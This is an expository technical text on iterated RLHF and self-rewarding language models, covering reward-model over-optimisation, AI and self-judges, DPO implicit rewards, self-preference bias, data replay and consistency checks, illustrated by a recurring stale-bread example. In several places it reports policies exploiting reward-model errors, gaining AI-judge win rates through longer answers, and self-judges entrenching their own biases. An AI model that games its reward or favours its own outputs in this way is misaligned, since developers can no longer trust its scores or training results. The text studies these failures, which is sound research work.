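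Repetition strengthens correct judgements in the same way. If the reward model scored the dry-air answers 1 point lower only because they were wrong, three rounds would cut their share from 20 per cent to 8, 3 and then 1. This gives developers a reason to reset the reference, and Ackermann and colleagues got much of their improvement from doing so. But if developers reset it every round, extra rounds also move the policy further towards over-optimisation, even if β never changes.

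### New labels on the policy's own outputs

A developer can instead collect new labels on the policy's current responses and train a new reward model on them. This can work because optimisation makes both good answers and the reward model's errors common enough in those responses to learn from. It works best before a mistake has spread to nearly every response. After that, both responses in most pairs contain the mistake, as happened in Hahm and colleagues' retraining.

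In 2022, Anthropic had crowdworkers compare responses from models that it updated about once a week. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, credit that work with the first use of the iterated approach. Anthropic wanted to improve reward models that were unreliable at high scores, where they had little training data, by collecting more responses in that range from better policies. It restarted the policy from the SFT model in each round.

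Wolf and colleagues tested the approach in a controlled experiment, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of people. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. A proxy reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters was trained on these labels, and PPO then optimised the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps. Most results are averages over eight runs. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the policies could move very far from their starting point.

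In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences, provided the policy restarted from the SFT model each round. This held even for reward models trained only on the latest round's 1,000 pairs, so the benefit did not come only from having more labels. Pooling the pairs from every round worked better still, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to the larger training set. Averaging the scores of successive reward models, or taking the lowest score, helped little with the smaller proxies and considerably more with the larger ones. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

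The starting point of each round mattered a great deal. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Retraining on similar data worked when the policy restarted from the SFT model. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's outputs becoming less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning little to choose between. The KL divergence also built up from round to round, as in the bread example. They also tried starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters. This improved steadily but had not caught up with restarting from the SFT model after four rounds, and it could not recover the runs that had over-optimised most.

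So a better reward model may not restore a policy that has already collapsed. This experiment used a policy that was tiny by current standards and almost no KL penalty, so a production model may become hard to recover at a quite different point.

The gold model's labels were also correct by definition, and this matters when a developer replaces people with an AI judge. The error in a reward model's score has two parts:

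r_model − r_people = (r_model − r_judge) + (r_judge − r_people)

New labels from the same judge can reduce the reward model's misfit but not the judge's own bias. Suppose the judge overrates the dry-air answers by half a point and the reward model's misfit adds another half-point. Even if retraining removed all of the misfit, three rounds that each continued from the last policy would raise the share of answers with the mistake from 20 to 53 per cent. Checking the reward model against new verdicts from the judge would not reveal the bias, because the two would agree closely.

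New human labels can remove the judge's half-point, provided people notice the mistake, which Wen and colleagues' time-limited evaluators often failed to do.

### The model as its own judge

Outside labels cost money even when another model supplies them. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) cites one multi-round method whose GPT-4 labels cost $34,000. A policy that labels its own pairs avoids most of that expense. It also avoids relying on a judge that stays the same while the policy improves, which was the main motive for *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024).

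Yuan and colleagues started their loop with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. People's preferences enter the loop only through the judging examples. To make these, they had a fine-tuned model write assessments of human-written answers and score them out of 5, then kept the assessments whose ranking matched people's.

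In each round, a separate chat model writes new prompts and the current policy writes four responses to each. The same policy then scores each response out of 5 by adding points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It scores each response three times and takes the average. The developers pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest and drop the pair if the scores are equal. Training the policy on these pairs with DPO produces the model that writes and scores responses in the next round. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

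The loop was not completely closed, because two other models took part. A chat model wrote the prompts, and Claude 2, another developer's model, compared checkpoints on 253 prompts to decide when each round should stop. Claude 2 wrote none of the training text and labelled none of the pairs, but its comparisons may have ended a round before the policy got worse.

Over the two rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9 to 15.4 and then to 20.4 per cent, while its average response grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. The win rates are not adjusted for length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may partly explain the gain. Their human evaluation showed the same trend, but it covered only 50 prompts, and the researchers judged the responses themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one.

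The policy gained little on mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues infer that the method mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Some fixed-answer scores fell over the two rounds, with GSM8K dropping from 60.3 to 57.7 and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 57.5 to 53.1, while MMLU did not change. A model that cannot tell a correct proof from an incorrect one can learn little about proofs from its own judgments. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this weakness by having the model judge each step of a mathematical solution separately.

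As a judge, the model agreed with human rankings 78.7 per cent of the time at first, then 80.4 and 81.7 per cent after successive rounds, although neither round included new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging improved because it is itself a form of instruction following. If so, the loop can produce somewhat better labels than it began with, which no fixed reward model can do. But the test used 541 examples, so a rise of 3 points could be partly due to chance. The test responses were also written by people, whereas in training the judge scores the model's own. Kutalev and Markoff's preference model was much less accurate on its target model's responses than on other models', so the result doesn't establish that the judge got better at the task it performs in training.

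A model's accuracy as a judge depends heavily on how the developer asks for the judgment. With a differently worded 5-point scale, the agreement of Yuan and colleagues' SFT model with human rankings fell from 65.1 to 26.6 per cent. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried the self-rewarding prompt on eight chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench ranged from 17 to 50 per cent, largely because the models often gave both responses the same mark. They then asked each model a yes-or-no question about each response and compared the probabilities of "Yes", which raised accuracy to between 60 and 78 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates their method's advantage, because they had selected the wording of the questions for each category, and mismatched questions cut one model's accuracy from 78 to 58 per cent. Still, a small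 model's probabilities evidently contain more information about quality than the marks it writes down.

### Judging by probabilities

A model trained with DPO can judge responses itself, using the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref). *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this reward in a method called DICE. DICE starts with a model already trained with DPO, samples 16 responses to each prompt, and pairs the responses with the highest and lowest implicit reward. After another round of DPO, the new policy becomes the judge and the previous policy becomes the reference.

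This judge measures how much the last round of training raised a response's probability. If that round reached its optimum, the implicit reward differs from the reward it optimised only by a constant for each prompt, so the new judge ranks responses exactly as the old reward did. Although the judge is updated every round, in this ideal case it behaves like the fixed reward model at the start of the section, and the dry-air mistake again rises from 20 to 40 to 65 per cent. Real training departs from this case because it stops short of the optimum and because DICE trains on rankings instead of scores. The implicit reward also has to generalise from old pairs to new responses, which can add both useful judgements and new errors.

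On 500 pairs of the policy's own responses, the policy's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8 per cent of the time. The figure was 62.4 per cent for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6 per cent for an outside one trained on 555,000 pairs. The policy can therefore be a comparatively good judge of its own text, at least as measured by agreement with GPT-4o.

In the first round, the responses chosen by the implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than those rejected. Training on such pairs alone raised the raw win rate of a Zephyr model from 10.7 to 15.4 per cent, but its length-controlled win rate rose only from 12.7 to 13.3, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues subtract α times the response's length from its reward, choosing α so that chosen and rejected responses have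 about the same average length. With that correction, the length-controlled win rate reached 18.9 per cent. Doubling α lowered it to 14.4 and shortened the answers to 876 characters, less than half their previous length.

SeRA, by Ko and colleagues, uses implicit rewards to choose training pairs. It keeps the pairs in which the chosen response leads by the widest margin, both from the original dataset and from the policy's new samples, on the assumption that narrow margins indicate ambiguous or noisy labels. In an experiment with a small model, this selection produced a policy whose implicit reward correlated closely with GPT-4's scores and only weakly with response length. But a wide margin reflects the policy's confidence, which can be misplaced. If the policy has already learned to prefer the dry-air explanation, an old pair that marks the starch answer as better will have a narrow or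 negative margin, so the filter would tend to discard the pairs that could correct the mistake.

A self-judge can also measure how strongly it prefers one response. In *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the judge compares two responses labelled A and B, and the probabilities it gives the two letters become the training target. If it prefers response A with a probability of 0.6, training stops widening the gap between their implicit rewards when A leads by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening it.

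In that method, the SFT model remains both the judge and the reference throughout, so the training target does not change. Continued training therefore does not compound the judge's errors, but the judge cannot improve either. A 7-billion-parameter chat model trained this way on only 200 prompts beat its original version in 95 per cent of summarisation comparisons. Zhai and colleagues report that most smaller models judged hardly better than chance until they were fine-tuned on human preferences.

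### Where the gains stop

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) ran the self-rewarding loop on Llama-3 and Llama-2 models of about 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy on five sets of questions with fixed answers. They used the implicit reward as the judge because prompting models of this size for scores made performance fall from the first round. The table shows their results without added safeguards, alongside results from Yuan and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues. The DICE rows include that method's length correction and some replay of earlier preference data.

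| Loop and model | Measure | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 2 70B | Raw win rate | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| DICE, Zephyr | Length-controlled win rate | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 |
| DICE, Llama-3-8B | Length-controlled win rate | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 |
| Implicit reward, Llama-3 | Accuracy on five tests | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Implicit reward, Llama-2 | Accuracy on five tests | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 |

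The second round of DICE improved both models less than half as much as the first, and Chen and colleagues saw no continuous improvement beyond three rounds. Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of preference training and expect the effect to saturate. In the CREAM experiments, Llama-3's score barely changed and Llama-2's fell by more than 9 points. The scores in the two bottom rows come from a stricter kind of test, because an AI judge's bias toward long or well-formatted answers cannot raise them.

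Wang and colleagues also ran the loop with an outside reward model as the labeller. Llama-2 then rose to 58.9 and 59.4, a gain of 10 points, instead of losing 9 points and falling to 40.1. The policy wrote all the responses in both versions, so the collapse came from the labels. This is one of the clearest results available on who should write and who should label, although the comparison favours the outside labeller, which also had access to the correct answers for the tasks.

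The self-judge's rankings were unstable as well. After the first round of ordinary self-rewarding on Llama-3, successive judges ranked a pair of responses in the same order only 39 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. A model trained on such labels learns one ordering in one round and a different one in the next.

The published loops mostly use models from 2023 and 2024, and a stronger model may well judge its own outputs better and for more rounds. Llama-3 held up better than Llama-2 under the same procedure, which is consistent with this, but other differences between the two models could also explain the result.

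### A judge that prefers its own text

Language models tend to rate their own writing too highly, which is called self-preference bias. This can decide the winner of a comparison between two developers' models. When a model judges two of its own responses, a uniform bonus for its own text cancels out, but a bias towards the response more typical of the model can still affect which one it prefers. Ko and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues, warn that a policy can give miscalibrated rewards to individual responses. It is hard to tell from the self-rewarding experiments how much of the drift comes from self-preference bias and how much from ordinary misjudgement.

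The mathematics is easiest when typicality is the whole reward. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a loop in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy, r = log π_t(y|x). Putting that into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the loop settles on whichever answer was more likely at the start. Suppose only two texts are possible, one for each explanation of stale bread. If the dry-air explanation has a probability of 20 per cent under the SFT model, it falls to 6 per cent after one round and 0.4 per cent after two. If it starts at 60 per cent, it rises to 69, 84 and then 96 per cent over three rounds.

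Fu and colleagues prove that such a loop does settle. Their measure of failure is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most likely response a probability of at most 1 − δ. With n pairs per round and T rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this share is at most

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability that the starting model gives to its most likely response. The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its most likely response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between such a response and the second most likely one. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor starting model.

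"Poor" here means undecided. The theorem does not establish whether the most likely response is correct or whether people would prefer it, and Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. They also describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the theorem does not support this, since a model that starts by favouring the dry-air answer ends up certain of it. The method can still help where a model's favourite answer is usually right, and they cite reasoning tasks on which log-probability rewards did better than trained reward models.

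The bound is also weaker evidence for repetition than it looks. Because c covers the starting model too, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The second term in the bracket is therefore never larger than the first, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. For answers of ordinary length, c is tiny. If every token in a 100-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. That makes 1/√c nearly 200, and the bound is uninformative until the number of pairs is very large.

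### Replaying old data

Chen and colleagues worried that a model trained only on its own labels would keep reinforcing what it already favoured and forget what it had learned in the first round of DPO, so they mixed pairs from the original preference dataset into each round. They tried five proportions with Zephyr, and an even split gave the best result over two rounds.

Replaying old human-labelled pairs can counteract a mistake if those pairs contain it. If the self-judge overrates the dry-air answer by 1 point, it picks that answer in 73 per cent of otherwise equal pairs. If people chose it in only 20 per cent of the replayed pairs, an equal mix of the two sets lowers the overall rate to about 47 per cent, and training slightly discourages the mistake. Replay can't correct a habit that first appears in a later policy, because nobody has labelled examples of it.

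In the first round, the effect of replay depended on the length correction. Replay raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate from 13.3 to 15.9 without the correction, but only from 18.9 to 19.0 with it. Replay may matter more in later rounds, when the policy has moved further. Chen and colleagues call the replayed pairs human preference data, but the pairs come from UltraFeedback, whose responses were rated by GPT-4. Replay therefore pulled the policy back towards a larger model's judgments, and the gain is not evidence about replaying human judgments.

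### Checking the judge against itself

CREAM tries to stop the model from learning labels it cannot reproduce. The current policy and the one before it each rank the same five responses to a prompt. The share of pairs that both order the same way, averaged over all prompts, is the consistency rate C, and the training loss becomes

L = C · L_DPO(chosen, rejected) + (1 − C) · L_DPO(rejected, chosen)

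If the two rankings always agree, this is ordinary DPO. If C is 0.5, the terms favor both responses equally, so the pair provides no signal about which is better. At C = 0.73, the value for Llama-3 after the first round with this method, training stops increasing the chosen response's lead in implicit reward at about 1 point.

The consistency check helped both models. After two rounds, Llama-3 reached 83.4 with the check and 80.7 without it, while Llama-2 reached 50.5 with it and 40.1 without it. A simpler penalty, which restrains how far training can move the two responses' probabilities apart relative to the reference model, kept Llama-2 at 48.1. So the check helped the weaker model mostly by preventing damage, and the simpler penalty prevented most of that damage too.

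Comparing successive versions of one model can expose unstable labels but not stable errors, because a policy that overrates the dry-air answer in every round will rank it the same way each time. In the CREAM experiments, consistency rose to 0.92 in the second round, which could mean that the judge had become more reliable or only more fixed in its judgments. After one round, Llama-2 averaged 50.2 when its rankings were compared with those of an outside reward model, and 48.8 when they were compared with those of its own previous version. The choice made almost no difference to Llama-3. Llama-2, the weaker model, had more errors that a comparison with its previous version could not detect.

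Other methods add more internal judges. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) seeks agreement among the different ways one model can reward a response. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, which gives the model a third role, judging its own judgements, and trains on those verdicts too. It does this because a judge that stops improving eventually limits the policy and invites reward hacking. Meta-Rewarding also corrects explicitly for length. But if the model lacks the knowledge that dry air does not make bread stale, it will probably lack it in all three roles.

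With a small set of human labels on each round's outputs, a developer could detect errors that these internal checks cannot. If the judge's agreement with people fell while its agreement with the previous round's judge rose, the loop would be settling on the wrong preferences, and the developer could stop before the next round reinforced them.
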